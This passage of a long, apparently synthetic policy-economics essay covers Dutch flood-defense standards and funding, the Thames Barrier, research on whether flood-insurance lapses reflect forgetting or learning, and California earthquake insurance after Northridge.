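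If wealth grows by 2% a year, it doubles in about 35 years, so the chance of a flood should halve in that time. With van Dantzig's α, this requires raising the dike by 27 centimeters, plus whatever it has lost by sinking. A fixed legal standard can therefore become too weak even if everyone obeys it. Economists later derived more efficient standards using an improved model from *Optimal Strategies for Flood Prevention*.

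### Standards, inspections and taxes

Since 2017, Dutch law has set a maximum yearly chance of flooding for each stretch of the main dikes. The Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Brief van de Minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2026), a letter from the infrastructure minister to parliament, explains that these limits are meant to keep the yearly chance of dying in a flood to at most 1 in 100,000 for everyone living behind the dikes, after allowing for evacuation. For example, if half of an area's residents would get out in time and a flood would kill 1% of those who stayed, it would kill 1 resident in 200, so the yearly chance of a flood could be at most 1 in 500.

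The standard is stricter where a flood could kill many people at once, cause great economic damage or disable vital infrastructure. All the main defenses must meet their standards by 2050. Dike managers periodically assess whether they do, and the ministry reviews the standards every 12 years. These checks can restart work after the public has lost interest, much as the engineers' findings in the 1980s led to the Maeslant barrier.

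Much of the money comes from the water boards, regional authorities that manage dikes, drainage and sewage treatment. Some are centuries older than the Dutch state. They have elected members and levy their own taxes, so dikes do not have to compete with schools and hospitals for funding. The Hollandse Delta board covers islands south of Rotterdam, including Goeree-Overflakkee, which flooded in 1953. It will raise its tax by an average of 10% in 2027, according to Omroep Archipel's *Waterschap verhoogt belasting en stelt een deel van het werk uit* (2026). A tenant living alone will pay €272, and a family that owns a €370,000 home will pay €638. The board is postponing some work to limit the increase, but is giving priority to safety.

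Corey Rabeaux could drop his flood policy in Louisiana when the bill went up, but a family on Goeree-Overflakkee can't opt out of the tax for its dike. To pay less, the family would have to persuade enough other voters to elect a board that would cut the tax. Dutch protection can still decay, but only if many people act together, whereas American flood insurance coverage shrinks as individual households stop paying.

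The national government pays for flood protection through the Delta Fund, a separate budget for water projects. According to the Delta Programme, the national plan for flood protection and water supply, the ministry and the water boards each pay half the cost of upgrading the main dikes. A second Delta Act, in force since 2012, almost 60 years after the flood, created the fund and the post of delta commissioner.

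The commissioner must propose next steps to the cabinet every year, and the cabinet sends the proposal to parliament around the September budget. Parliament therefore has to consider flood protection even in years without floods. Commissioner Co Verdaas advised in the Nationaal Deltaprogramma's *Deltaprogramma 2026* that the present Delta Works would last for decades but that the country would eventually need new ones.

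### Unfinished dikes and overdue maintenance

These arrangements have not kept the work on schedule. After ten years of the current dike program, 230 of the 1,400 kilometers that need strengthening meet the standard, according to the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat. That is an average of 23 kilometers a year, and finishing by 2050 would take almost 49. At the present pace, the work would last until about 2077. Large projects often start slowly, so the pace may improve. But the minister reported that costs were rising faster than inflation and that projects had missed some of their milestones.

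The Delta Programme's *Choosing, sharing and adapting* estimates that its measures for 2015 to 2050 will cost €38 billion, give or take €4 billion, against a budget of €29 billion. Omroep Archipel's *Provincie vraagt Rijk om oplossing voor tekort van 12 miljard euro* reports that the province of South Holland sees a larger gap, with €40 billion needed and €28 billion available.

Maintenance has also fallen behind. In 2025 two of the country's six storm surge barriers did not meet their legal requirements, according to EenVandaag's *Onderhoud stormvloedkeringen loopt achter en dat leidt tot zorgen*. Rijkswaterstaat, the national public works agency, rated the barriers' condition as only moderate for the first time. The Maeslant barrier is allowed to fail to close at most once in 100 attempts, and the software that operates it needs replacing. Harold van Waveren, a senior flood-safety adviser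 at the agency, said the country was still safe because staff were watching the barriers more closely and could close them by hand.

Upkeep is probably harder to lock in than construction, because few people outside the agency will notice if it puts off replacing a barrier's software for another year, while everyone can see a half-built dam. An estimate from mid-2025 put Rijkswaterstaat's maintenance shortfall at €34.5 billion for roads, waterways and water defenses, according to Rijksoverheid's *Beperkte mogelijkheden om te investeren in infrastructuur* (2026). The cabinet later found an extra €18 billion for infrastructure, but that money will also go to rail, roads and bridges, according to Blik op Nieuws' *Mega investering van 18 miljard euro voor onderhoud en vernieuwing*. Part of it will go to the IJmuiden pumping station, which keeps an area with 4 million residents dry.

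These shortfalls are weak evidence that the Dutch are losing interest. The country spends about 1% of its GDP, or just over €11 billion a year, on flood defenses, fresh water and climate adaptation. The gap exists largely because the task has grown. The sea is rising, many structures are old, and more dikes need upgrading than expected. DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Verdaas called for spending at least 2% of GDP and preparing to replace the Maeslant barrier. He pointed to that summer's extremes, when the Rhine fell to its lowest level in 80 years, so recent experience evidently still helps in arguing for more money.

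A lower safety standard would be better evidence of decay, and the minister plans to lower several. For one stretch of dike on the island of Terschelling, the maximum allowed yearly chance of flooding would rise from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 100. On another island, Schiermonnikoog, it would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, making most of a planned dike upgrade unnecessary.

The minister says that the 2017 standards assumed too little evacuation and that better flood models now predict fewer deaths in some areas. The 1 in 100,000 limit on a resident's chance of dying in a flood would not change. But he also argued that needlessly strict standards take money from dikes that urgently need it, and officials in the north wanted different treatment for the islands. The changes may well be sensible corrections. Still, a government under financial pressure has more reason to look for standards that are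 too strict than too lax, and governments elsewhere have weakened safety laws outright.

### The river floods of 1993 and 1995

New floods could also explain why the Dutch effort lasted so long. Along the rivers, the effort had already weakened by the 1970s. Residents protested when dike upgrades meant demolishing old houses and spoiling the landscape, and the government lowered the river standard from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 1,250 per year. Many upgrades remained unfinished.

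The Meuse then flooded towns in the south in December 1993. In early 1995, authorities evacuated about 250,000 people because they feared the river dikes would break. The dikes held, so this was a near miss that did little harm compared with the disaster it could have caused. Parliament quickly passed an emergency law to speed up work on the dikes, and the government later gave the rivers more room by moving some dikes back and lowering floodplains.

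The river defenses therefore fit the pattern of decay and revival quite well. The coastal defenses are much stronger evidence for lock-in, because the government redesigned the Eastern Scheldt barrier in the 1970s and began building the Maeslant barrier in 1991, before either river flood. The Flood Defences Act, however, which gave the standards general legal force, took effect only in 1996. The bill predated the floods, but it is hard to know how much longer parliament would have taken to pass it without them.

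### Is the Netherlands a fair model?

About a quarter of the Netherlands lies below sea level, and more than half is prone to flooding from the sea, lakes or large rivers. A Dutch government that neglected its dikes would endanger a large share of its voters. Most American voters live outside mapped floodplains, so they have less reason to support spending on flood protection. The Dutch experience may therefore be a poor guide to dangers that seem remote to most people.

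The Dutch also had a long history of building defenses after floods. A 1916 flood on the Zuiderzee, a large inlet of the North Sea, helped bring about a law to close it off, and a 32-kilometer dam did so in 1932. The institutions that kept the Delta Works going were partly the product of earlier disasters.

But geography and tradition can't be the whole explanation. The country had both in 1939, along with water boards that levied their own taxes, and the southwestern dikes still stayed too low after Wemelsfelder published his warning that year. TU Delft's *Economic Optimization Example* notes that before 1953, engineers strengthened dikes mainly from practical experience and did not design them for a specified level of safety. After the flood, the country gained a numerical target and a law that committed national money to a list of projects. These are the most likely reasons that the response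 lasted, although one country's experience isn't enough to determine how much each contributed.

### Britain and the Thames Barrier

Britain is a partial comparison, because the same storm killed 307 people in England. A government committee soon recommended looking into a barrier across the Thames to protect London. But large ships still used the docks upstream, and a barrier with openings wide enough for them would have been difficult and expensive to build. The scientist Hermann Bondi argued for a barrier again in a report in the 1960s, and Parliament authorized it in 1972. It began operating in 1982, 29 years after the flood, whereas the Dutch had opened their first barrier in less than six years.

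Faster forgetting in Britain does not fully explain the difference. The flood killed far fewer people in England than in the Netherlands and left central London largely unharmed, so there was less pressure to act. A Thames barrier also became less of an obstacle to shipping as the docks moved downstream.

The Thames Barrier also counts against a simple version of the lock-in view. The plan survived for 19 years even though no law required Britain to build the barrier and no comparable flood struck London. Engineers and officials can evidently keep pursuing a proposal long after most of the public has stopped thinking about the danger. The Delta Act may still have made the Dutch response faster and more complete, since it covered a whole region while the Thames legislation mainly concerned one city.

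Once the barriers were built, both countries had protection that stayed in place without a new decision each year. A better test of legal standards would compare spending on ordinary flood defenses. England has no national law that sets a safety level for each stretch of dike, and its government decides how much to spend on defenses in periodic budget reviews. If legal standards help sustain protection in addition to the physical structures, English spending should rise more sharply after floods and fall further between them than Dutch spending.

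## Forgetting or learning: the evidence that could tell them apart

Insurance records don't show whether a homeowner who drops her flood policy after five dry years has stopped thinking about the flood or has lowered her estimate of the risk. The two explanations make more clearly different predictions about people whose homes didn't flood, newcomers, and floods that reveal little about a household's own risk.

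If availability drives purchases, a televised flood should lead people who stayed dry to buy insurance, even if the river is nothing like their own. A destructive flood should also have a larger effect than a minor one, because it is more vivid. If people instead estimate their risk from evidence, they should respond most to floods nearby or in places with similar rivers. The amount of damage shouldn't matter to someone who is estimating only how often floods happen. Someone who learns only from her own years in a town should ignore floods elsewhere.

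Both views predict that newcomers will buy less insurance than people who lived through the flood, since newcomers neither remember it nor have it in their own record. Comparing towns is more useful. If residents forget, the number of policies should fall even in towns where hardly anyone moves. Policies should fall fastest in towns where many people arrive if residents remember the flood but newcomers don't know about it.

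### Floods on television

Gallagher tested the first prediction with television markets, the groups of counties that receive the same local news. The Minneapolis market, for example, stretches more than 400 miles, from the Iowa border almost to Canada, so many towns in it are far from any given flood but see the same reports. Other towns are close to a flood but belong to a different market.

Unflooded towns in the same market as a flooded town increased their insurance take-up by about a third as much as the flooded town did. Towns in the five closest unflooded counties also bought more insurance, but most of this effect disappeared once Gallagher accounted for the shared market. Within a market, distant towns responded as strongly as nearby ones.

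He also searched the closed captions of local news broadcasts from 2003 to 2007. Stations in markets with a declared flood ran more than three times as many stories about large floods as stations elsewhere. They ran 4.3 times as many if the flooding hit an above-average share of the market's population. Take-up in the dry parts of a market also rose with the share of the market that flooded, though the estimate is imprecise.

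These results favor availability, because people learning about their own risk should take into account how far away the flood was. But the response lasted longer than one would expect if it depended on vivid images. In each of the first five years after the flood, take-up in the dry towns was 2.8% to 3.6% above its earlier level, although the news coverage presumably ended much sooner. Some viewers may have learned something lasting from the reports, such as that homeowners insurance doesn't cover floods.

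Distance did matter for towns in the closest unflooded county. Their take-up rose by 4.6% in the second and third years, even if they belonged to another television market. Residents may have learned from their neighbors' flood, or some of their own streets may have flooded too.

### Similar rivers and cheap floods

Gallagher next asked whether people respond more to a flood that is relevant to them. For each unflooded county, he found the county in the same television market with the most similar history of declared floods. If that county flooded, a careful learner should take it as a warning about her own risk. Homeowners responded no more strongly to these floods than to others. The estimated response was slightly larger when the most similar county had stayed dry, but the difference was not statistically significant.

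This result is evidence against learning by well-informed homeowners, but the learning explanation no longer depends on homeowners being well informed. Few know their own county's flood history, let alone which other county has a similar one. Someone with so little information might reasonably treat any flood in the region as weak evidence about their own river. The result therefore fits both availability and learning by people who know very little.

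Insurance purchases rose about equally after cheap and expensive floods, which favors the view that people were learning how often floods occur. If people bought insurance because the damage was vivid, purchases should have risen more after expensive floods.

However, the comparison is too coarse to rule out an effect of vividness. Gallagher split 836 floods at the median cost, which was $20 of federal aid per resident. Costs ranged from under $1 to $12,440, with a mean of $70, so the expensive half combines a few catastrophes with many floods that cost little more than the median. Because the figures average the cost over everyone in the affected counties, a flood that destroyed one neighborhood in a populous county could also count as cheap, even though everyone in the county saw pictures of it.

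### Growing towns and shrinking towns

Between 1990 and 2007, the population grew in 56% of the communities that Gallagher studied. After a flood, insurance rose by the same amount in growing and shrinking communities. It then fell quickly in the growing ones but stayed close to its higher level in the shrinking ones.

The shrinking towns are a problem for the view that people drop their insurance because they forget the flood. These towns had fewer newcomers, so a few years after the flood, most residents had lived through it. If memories fade at about the same rate everywhere, these residents should have dropped their insurance too.

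But growing towns also have more new houses than shrinking ones, and builders may have put those houses on higher ground or raised them to meet the flood program's rules. Their owners would have less reason to buy insurance even if they knew about the flood. Gallagher measured insurance as policies per person, so new residents who didn't buy it would lower the figure even if every earlier policyholder renewed.

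Tax records measure migration into a county more directly. Gallagher used them to compare counties with high and low migration and found no significant difference in the response to floods, although the estimates were larger where fewer people arrived. The American Economic Association's *Will there be a spike in flood insurance take-up in 2016?* (2016) reports that insurance take-up fell faster in communities with significant in-migration. This overstates the evidence, because take-up fell faster in towns with growing populations, and the migration data did not confirm this pattern. The county data may also be too broad to detect the effect, since one county can contain both a new suburb and a town that few people move to.

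### House prices after a flood

House prices provide a check that doesn't depend on insurance renewals. Buyers should offer less for a house they think is likely to flood. In *Flood Risk, Homeowner's Flood Risk Perception and Insurance*, Atreya (2013) worked with Susana Ferreira and Warren Kriesel to study sales in Dougherty County, Georgia, where Tropical Storm Alberto flooded 4,200 homes in 1994. Prices in the 100-year floodplain fell significantly, but the discount disappeared within four to nine years, depending on the statistical model.

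Atreya and Ferreira later used a map of the flooded area in Albany, the county's main city, in *Seeing is Believing?* (Wharton Risk Center, 2015). Just after the flood, flooded homes inside the floodplain sold for 48% less than dry homes outside it, a loss of about $38,000 on an average house. Flooded homes outside the floodplain sold for 36% less. Both discounts were gone after about six years. Homes in the floodplain that stayed dry did not become significantly cheaper.

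The timing of the price recovery matches the decline in insurance, but the price of a flooded house may recover because the owner repairs the damage, even if buyers' beliefs about flood risk don't change. Floodplain homes that stayed dry are a better test because they needed no repairs, and their prices show no clear sign that buyers had become more afraid of floods. Buyers may have reacted only to visible damage. Or they may have concluded that a house that stayed dry in such a severe flood was safer than its location on the flood map suggested, which would be sensible learning.

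Prices fell and recovered in a similar way elsewhere. *Changes in implicit flood risk premiums* (Bin and Landry, 2013) examined sales in Pitt County, North Carolina, around several storms. According to Bin and Landry's *Property Values and Flood Risk*, homes in flood zones sold for less than others between 1998 and 2002, a period that includes Hurricane Floyd in 1999. Between 2002 and 2008, being in a flood zone had no significant effect on the price.

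A recovery in house prices after a flood can't show whether anyone forgot the flood. Most people who buy a house seven years after a flood weren't bidding the year after it, and some may have come from another state. These buyers may know little about the flood, so prices could recover even if every flooded resident remembered it perfectly.

Buyers also sometimes respond to official information. *Climate Risk and Beliefs in New York Floodplains* (Gibson and Mullins, 2020) found that homes that had escaped flooding in Superstorm Sandy lost 11% of their value when new maps placed them in the floodplain. This favors learning, since the maps added information without any new flood. But buyers may also have expected higher insurance premiums once the maps took effect, which would lower prices even if the maps didn't change their beliefs about flood risk.

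### Friends in flooded places

*Social interactions and households' flood insurance decisions* (Hu 2022) found that households bought 1–5% more flood insurance when friends who lived far away had been exposed to a flood or to a campaign promoting flood insurance. A flood several states away is almost no evidence about flood risk at home, so the increase is hard to explain as learning about that risk, though the households could still have learned something about insurance.

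Xu and Box-Couillard (2022), in *Social Learning about Climate Risks*, studied flood insurance purchases after Hurricanes Harvey and Irma in 2017. They used Facebook friendships between counties, adjusted for the number of users, to estimate the share of each county's social ties that were to flooded places. They estimated that the number of policies would have risen 43% in an unflooded county whose ties were all to flooded places. The actual share in unflooded counties averaged about 4%, which implies a rise of 1.8%, or 81,000 policies over three years. New purchases responded about six times as strongly as renewals.

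Among unflooded counties, those on the coast, near the flooding or in the same television market as a flooded county did not respond more strongly than the rest. Some of the effect Gallagher attributed to television news may therefore have come from conversations, since people in the same market are also likely to have friends and relatives in each other's towns. But Harvey and Irma were national news, so local stations may have mattered less than usual.

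Xu and Box-Couillard interpret the purchases as learning, partly because belief that global warming is happening also rose in counties with stronger ties to the flooded areas. But a person can become more convinced of global warming without changing her estimate of the chance that her own house will flood. The purchases could also reflect availability, since a call from a friend whose house has flooded could make a flood easier to imagine. The study covers only three years after the storms, so it also provides little evidence about how the response fades.

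### New York after Sandy

Petkov and Ortega (2025), in *Learning from experience*, attribute the lasting rise in insurance just outside New York's floodplain to changed beliefs about the risk. In their working paper, take-up there rose from about 26 policies per 100 houses to about 43 and stayed near that level for the next eight years. It rose most where more of the buildings had flooded.

This decline is too slow for either the forgetting view or the version of the learning model that best fits the national data. With a δ of 0.84, the value implied by a four-year half-life, only a quarter of the effect would remain after eight years. A homeowner who gives old floods their full weight would behave much more like these New Yorkers. If she had never seen a flood on her street, the first one could also change her estimate a lot.

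Petkov and Ortega checked whether rules explained the difference between the two areas by looking at the types of policy people bought. Inside the floodplain, half or more of the extra policies were three-year group policies linked to disaster aid. When these expired, residents had to buy regular policies at much higher premiums to stay insured, and most did not. Outside the floodplain, almost all the extra policies were a cheaper type, costing about $400 a year, that FEMA offered only to homes there with few past losses.

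The price difference makes it hard to tell what residents believed. People inside the floodplain may have remembered Sandy just as well but found insurance too expensive, while people outside may have kept renewing a cheap policy out of habit. The data are policy counts for small census areas and don't identify households, so some of the later policies may belong to newcomers.

New flood maps probably don't explain the rise. FEMA released preliminary maps in the first half of 2013 that placed many of these homes in the floodplain. Petkov and Ortega compared people who bought insurance in the three months before March 2013 with those who bought in the three months after. If the maps had prompted many purchases, the later group should have been larger, but it was slightly smaller.

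### When the disaster doesn't happen

Near misses are a useful test because people get a warning without the damage. A careful learner would treat a hurricane that turns away at the last moment as evidence that hurricanes threaten the area, and would attribute the escape partly to luck.

Experiments suggest that a near miss can make people less cautious even when it doesn't change their estimate of the risk. In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) told some participants about earlier storms that had by chance done them no harm. These participants were less likely to buy flood insurance than those who weren't told. In a second experiment, hearing about a near miss also made people less willing to evacuate, even when the researchers told them the probability of damage. Learning about the probability can't easily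 explain this result, since the participants already knew it, and the near miss seems instead to have made the same probability feel less dangerous.

How a near miss is described affects how people respond to it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), the same three researchers found that a near miss encouraged protection when people saw it as a disaster that almost happened, but discouraged protection when they saw it as a disaster that did not happen. The choices were hypothetical, so the experiments can't show how large the effect is among people paying real premiums or how long it lasts.

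Evidence from real near misses is mixed. Bakkensen, Ding and Ma describe a study of a county that a disaster narrowly missed, where the prices of homes in flood zones fell by 19% relative to other homes. Buyers there evidently took the event as a warning. In August 2011, 14 months before Hurricane Sandy, New York officials shut down public transport and evacuated hospitals ahead of Hurricane Irene, but the storm weakened and caused little flooding in the city. Petkov and Ortega found that flood insurance take-up hardly changed, so Irene didn't scare many New Yorkers into buying insurance or reassure many into dropping it.

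### Following the same households

To tell forgetting from learning, researchers would need to follow the same households from before a flood until several years after it. Each year, they would ask people how likely they thought a flood was and how much damage they expected. They would also record premiums, insurance requirements, renewals and moves, and interview the new residents when a house changed hands. They would need to follow households in similar towns that did not flood as well, to estimate what would have happened without the flood.

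If the people who stayed kept their policies and newcomers didn't buy any, turnover would explain the decline. If the people who stayed lowered their estimates of the risk and then let their policies lapse, either forgetting or discounting could be responsible. If their estimates stayed high while their policies lapsed, the cause would more likely be price, weak enforcement or procrastination. Gallagher suggested a simpler check, comparing new policyholders with those who renew, but could not get the data.

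Such a study would have to start before anyone knew where the next flood would be, but it could cover enough counties to make some floods likely. At the median rate of three declared floods in 18 years, a county has about a 60% chance of at least one in any five years, so a five-year study of 50 counties would probably capture floods in about 30 of them. Following people who move would be harder, and many households in a declared county would stay dry.

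Recent studies have some of the data needed to tell forgetting from learning. Towe and colleagues (2025) followed individual policies in Connecticut, but insurance records don't show what the policyholders believed. Petkov and Ortega could measure flooding building by building, but could only count policies by neighborhood. *Temporal Dynamics of Social Media Impact on Flood Insurance Take-Up* (Veigel 2026) examines the influence of social media at the county level, but county-level data can't distinguish a resident who drops her policy from one who moves away.

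Even a complete household study would not show why a resident lowers her estimate of flood risk after five dry years. She may have stopped thinking about the flood, or she may remember it clearly but consider it out of date. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by sending a randomly chosen half of the flooded households a photograph of their own street under water shortly before their insurance policies came up for renewal. A resident who remembered the flood would learn nothing new from the photograph, so if the households that received it renewed more often than the others, they had probably been forgetting.

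## Earthquake insurance and building safety in California

At the end of 1996, almost three years after the Northridge earthquake struck Los Angeles, 33% of California homeowners had earthquake insurance. By 2000 only 17% did, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Earthquake Coverage Experience Five Year Trend* (2002). This decline resembles the drop in coverage that follows a flood, but in 1997 most policyholders also received a different policy that cost more and covered less. California's experience can therefore be used to test whether people drop insurance because they stop worrying or because the insurance gets worse.

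Ordinary homeowners policies in California cover fires started by an earthquake, but not damage from the shaking. Mortgage lenders generally don't require earthquake insurance, so a lending requirement like the one for floodplains can't explain who buys it. Since 1985, every company that sells homeowners insurance in the state has had to offer earthquake coverage, but customers can decline it.

### From 5% to a third, and back to a sixth

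About 5% of homeowners had earthquake insurance in 1973, according to *The Roepke Lecture in Economic Geography Catastrophic Earthquake Insurance* (Palm, 1995). The share was 30.6% at the end of 1994, according to a state survey of insurers reproduced in *Earthquake Insurance Protection in California* (Roth, 1998). It never exceeded 16% between 2002 and 2016, according to *California earthquake insurance unpopularity* (Pothon, Gueguen and colleagues, 2019).

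| Date | Homeowners with earthquake insurance | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | about 5% | Palm |
| End of 1994 | 30.6% | Roth |
| End of 1996 | 33% | California Department of Insurance |
| End of 2000 | 17% | California Department of Insurance |
| 2002–2016 | never above 16% | Pothon and colleagues |

Take-up has stayed well above its level in the early 1970s. This may be partly due to the 1985 law, since households that receive an offer with every renewal at least know the insurance exists.

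The share of homeowners with earthquake insurance before 1994 is less certain. In Palm's surveys, about half of homeowners in Los Angeles and Santa Clara Counties said in 1993 that they were insured. Insurers' records for the end of 1994 show 36% in Los Angeles County and 47% in Santa Clara County. The surveys may have overstated coverage because insured people were more willing to answer a questionnaire about earthquakes, or because some respondents were thinking of a small state program that had briefly covered most homeowners in 1992. The insurers' records are probably the better guide to how many homeowners were insured, and the surveys are more useful for tracking changes over time.

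The newest state figures show a further decline in earthquake coverage among dwelling-fire policies, a basic kind of insurance that landlords often buy for rented houses. The share of these policies with earthquake coverage fell from 3.4% in the tables for 2024 (California Department of Insurance, 2025) to 2.9% in the tables published this July (California Department of Insurance, 2026). The number of earthquake policies in this group fell by 8%, while the average premium rose by 18%, from $807 to $953. Much of that increase came from larger amounts of coverage, since the price per $1,000 insured rose by only 7%.

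### Palm's surveys before and after Loma Prieta

The geographer Risa Palm surveyed California homeowners in the summer of 1989, a few months before the Loma Prieta earthquake killed more than 60 people in the San Francisco Bay Area and caused about $6 billion of damage. The survey covered 3,500 owner-occupiers in four counties (Palm and Hodgson, 1992, *Earthquake Insurance*). Palm surveyed the same counties again in 1990 and 1993. The table, from *Demand for Disaster Insurance* (Palm, 1998), shows the percentage of respondents who said they had earthquake insurance.

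| County | 1989 | 1990 | 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Clara | 40.4 | 50.9 | 54.0 |
| Contra Costa | 22.4 | 29.3 | 36.6 |
| San Bernardino | 29.2 | 34.6 | 42.6 |
| Los Angeles | 39.6 | 45.8 | 51.6 |

The Loma Prieta earthquake affected Santa Clara and Contra Costa Counties. Within a year, earthquake insurance coverage rose by 10.5 percentage points in Santa Clara County, but it also rose by 6.2 points in Los Angeles County, hundreds of miles to the south. If Los Angeles shows what would have happened in Santa Clara without the earthquake, the earthquake added only about 4 points. By 1993 this gap had shrunk to less than 2 points because Los Angeles had almost caught up.

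This could mean that the local effect of the earthquake faded within four years, although take-up in Santa Clara never fell. But Los Angeles is an imperfect comparison, because its residents saw the damage on the news and may have bought insurance in response, and southern California had strong earthquakes of its own in 1992. Differences of a few points could also be sampling error.

Pothon and colleagues, however, found no visible effect of Loma Prieta on the state as a whole. They attribute this partly to large deductibles, the part of a loss the policyholder pays, which left many owners with less than they expected and led them to cancel. Their method may also have missed a moderate increase. For the years before 1997 they inferred homeowners' concern mainly from premium income per resident, and they ignored annual changes below 15.5%. Palm's county figures are more direct evidence that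 people responded.

In these surveys, people who had bought insurance said their main reason was worry that an earthquake would destroy or badly damage their home. Income, age and home equity did not reliably distinguish them from the uninsured. Advice from friends and neighbors made almost no difference, although it had been important in the 1974 survey by Kunreuther and his co-authors. Palm suggests that earthquake insurance was so unusual in 1974 that people needed to know a policyholder before they would consider it.

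According to the publisher's summary of Palm (1992), *After a California Earthquake*, homeowners came to see the risk as greater after the Loma Prieta earthquake, but most remained fatalistic and took no steps to protect themselves. Those whose homes had been damaged were more likely to buy insurance.

### Northridge and the insurers' retreat

The Northridge earthquake of January 17, 1994, cost insurers $12.5 billion, more than all the earthquake premiums they had collected in the century. The first industry estimate, in February 1994, was only $2.5 billion, and it took about a year and a half to reach the final figure.

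Homeowners across the state heard that insurers were paying $30,000 to $50,000 per damaged home in the area, and many wanted earthquake coverage. Insurers did not want to sell it, but the 1985 law required them to offer it to anyone who bought a homeowners policy. They could legally avoid new earthquake customers only by not selling new homeowners policies. Roth reports that up to 90% of insurers stopped selling these policies or restricted sales.

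Insurers themselves had asked for the 1985 law. A lower court had ruled that homeowners could collect for earthquake damage without having paid for earthquake coverage, and the industry hoped that a separate, clearly labelled offer would end such claims. The state's supreme court later overturned the ruling, but the law remained.

The number of policies can miss much of the spike in demand for insurance just after a California earthquake, because insurers may limit sales. About 40% of homes in the Northridge area had earthquake insurance when the 1994 earthquake struck, and the share did not change that year because insurers were trying not to add policies. After two strong earthquakes in June 1992, homeowners flooded their agents with calls while most companies had temporary bans on new policies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AFTER THE QUAKES* (1992).

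Repealing the offer law was politically impossible because homeowners wanted to keep their coverage. The legislature instead created the California Earthquake Authority (CEA), a publicly managed insurer that private companies largely fund. Participating companies sell CEA policies to their homeowners insurance customers and pass the earthquake risk to the authority. When the CEA opened at the end of 1996, its participating companies held 72% of the homeowners insurance market.

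The CEA's policies covered less than earlier ones so that it could survive another earthquake like Northridge. Before 1994, a typical policy had a 10% deductible and cost about $2 to $2.50 a year per $1,000 of coverage. The CEA raised the deductible to 15%, excluded more kinds of damage, and charged about $3 per $1,000 for a wood-frame house on good soil, or up to $7 in riskier places.

For a house that would cost $150,000 to rebuild, the old policy cost $300 to $375 a year, and the owner paid the first $15,000 of any damage. A CEA policy would cost at least $450 a year, and perhaps $1,050, and the owner would pay the first $22,500. Roth notes that a house would normally have to be within 20 miles of the fault or on poor soil to suffer that much damage. He estimates that the CEA would have paid about $4 billion for Northridge, roughly half of what insurers paid for residential losses.

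The CEA expected to sell about 26,600 policies a week in its first year and sold about half as many. Insurers were also slow to return after it was created. They still had to contribute after a large earthquake in proportion to their share of earthquake policies, so a company could limit what it owed by selling fewer homeowners policies.

### Did people forget, or did the price drive them away?

The timing suggests that take-up fell because the product changed, not because public concern faded. Take-up was slightly higher at the end of 1996 than at the end of 1994, so it showed no decline over the second and third years after the earthquake. The California Department of Insurance found that the biggest drop came in 1997, when most policies became CEA-style "mini-policies". There is no obvious reason why public concern would have collapsed in that same year. Roth also reports that people who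 dropped their coverage complained about having to do so, which suggests that they were still concerned about earthquakes.

However, worry could have been fading since 1994, with its effects appearing all at once in 1997. Insurers were restricting new sales between 1994 and 1996, so a household that cancelled might have had trouble getting coverage again, and some people may have kept policies they would otherwise have dropped. The new contract then gave everyone a reason to reconsider the purchase at the same time.

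The department wrote that the number of insured homeowners "dwindles over time after a major earthquake" and that changes in price and coverage were not the only causes. It thought that memory also mattered, but its report doesn't separate the effects of these causes.

Pothon and colleagues tried to do so with a model in which homeowners compare the premium with the loss they expect. They assume that an uninsured owner expects to lose the whole house in a destructive earthquake, while an insured owner expects full compensation. The share who buy insurance is then

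take-up = [(*r* / (1 − *r*)) × (*K* / *P*)]^(1/β), up to a maximum of 100%

Here *r* is the yearly chance, as homeowners see it, that an earthquake will destroy their home. *K* is the value of the average insured house, *P* is the yearly premium and β measures how much people dislike risk. The researchers set *K* at $604,124 and used data for 1997 to 2016 to estimate *r* at 0.027% and β at 0.93. With the 2016 premium of $980, the formula gives a take-up of about 14%.

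Under the formula, take-up reaches 100% when the premium falls to about $160, a sixth of its 2016 level. At that price, insurance costs no more than the loss homeowners expect in an average year. Take-up would also reach 100% if perceived risk rose about sixfold. Homeowners would then believe there was a 64% chance of an earthquake at least as strong as Northridge somewhere in the state that year, while the scientific estimate was 15%. Pothon and colleagues conclude that price is the main obstacle, because correcting people's view of the risk would raise take-up only to 21%.

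That conclusion addresses why take-up is low more than why it fell. The researchers assumed that perceived risk stayed constant from 1997 to 2016. If homeowners became less worried in the late 1990s, the model can't capture that change and may attribute its effect to price. The model also leaves out the deductible, because the researchers assumed that buyers feel fully covered.

The state's figures allow a rough check of the formula. Between 1996 and 2000 the number of earthquake policies fell by 46%, while total premiums fell by only 18%, so the average premium rose by about 52%. According to the formula, this increase should have reduced take-up from 33% to about 21%, but take-up fell to 17%. Price would therefore account for about three-quarters of the decline, leaving four percentage points for the higher deductible, the narrower coverage and any loss of concern. Adjusting for inflation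 would slightly reduce the share explained by price. The check is not independent, because the researchers fitted the formula partly to data from the same years.

California also tried very cheap insurance in 1992, when a state fund charged homeowners $12 to $60 a year for up to $15,000 of earthquake coverage, intended to pay the deductible on a regular policy. About 90% of homeowners paid, but this is weak evidence that nearly everyone would choose insurance at a low price. Many of the people in Palm's 1993 survey who had paid said they thought they had to. Pothon and colleagues also describe the program as mandatory, though they count it as 100% take-up and show that their model reproduces that figure.

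The fund also shows why low prices are hard to sustain. The legislature repealed it within the year, partly because the insurance commissioner feared that it could not pay its claims in full. If the fund had still existed in 1994, it would have owed about $1.2 billion in claims from the Northridge earthquake and had about $400 million, enough to pay 33 cents on the dollar.

The evidence suggests that the worse product caused most of the sudden fall in 1997, and fading concern may have contributed to the slower decline afterward. An event study that counted only the years since Northridge would have attributed the whole decline to the passage of time.

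### Earthquakes that people feel but that do no damage

Small earthquakes offer a better test of memory, because they remind people of the danger without leading insurers to change their prices or stop selling. Lin (2014), in *Essays on the Demand for Catastrophe Insurance*, studied 1,585 California zip codes using insurance counts from 2005, 2007, 2009 and 2011. She used reports that internet users sent to the U.S. Geological Survey to identify where people had felt an earthquake. She compared take-up in zip codes that had shaken recently with take-up in others, controlling for earlier take-up, underlying seismic risk and regional price differences.

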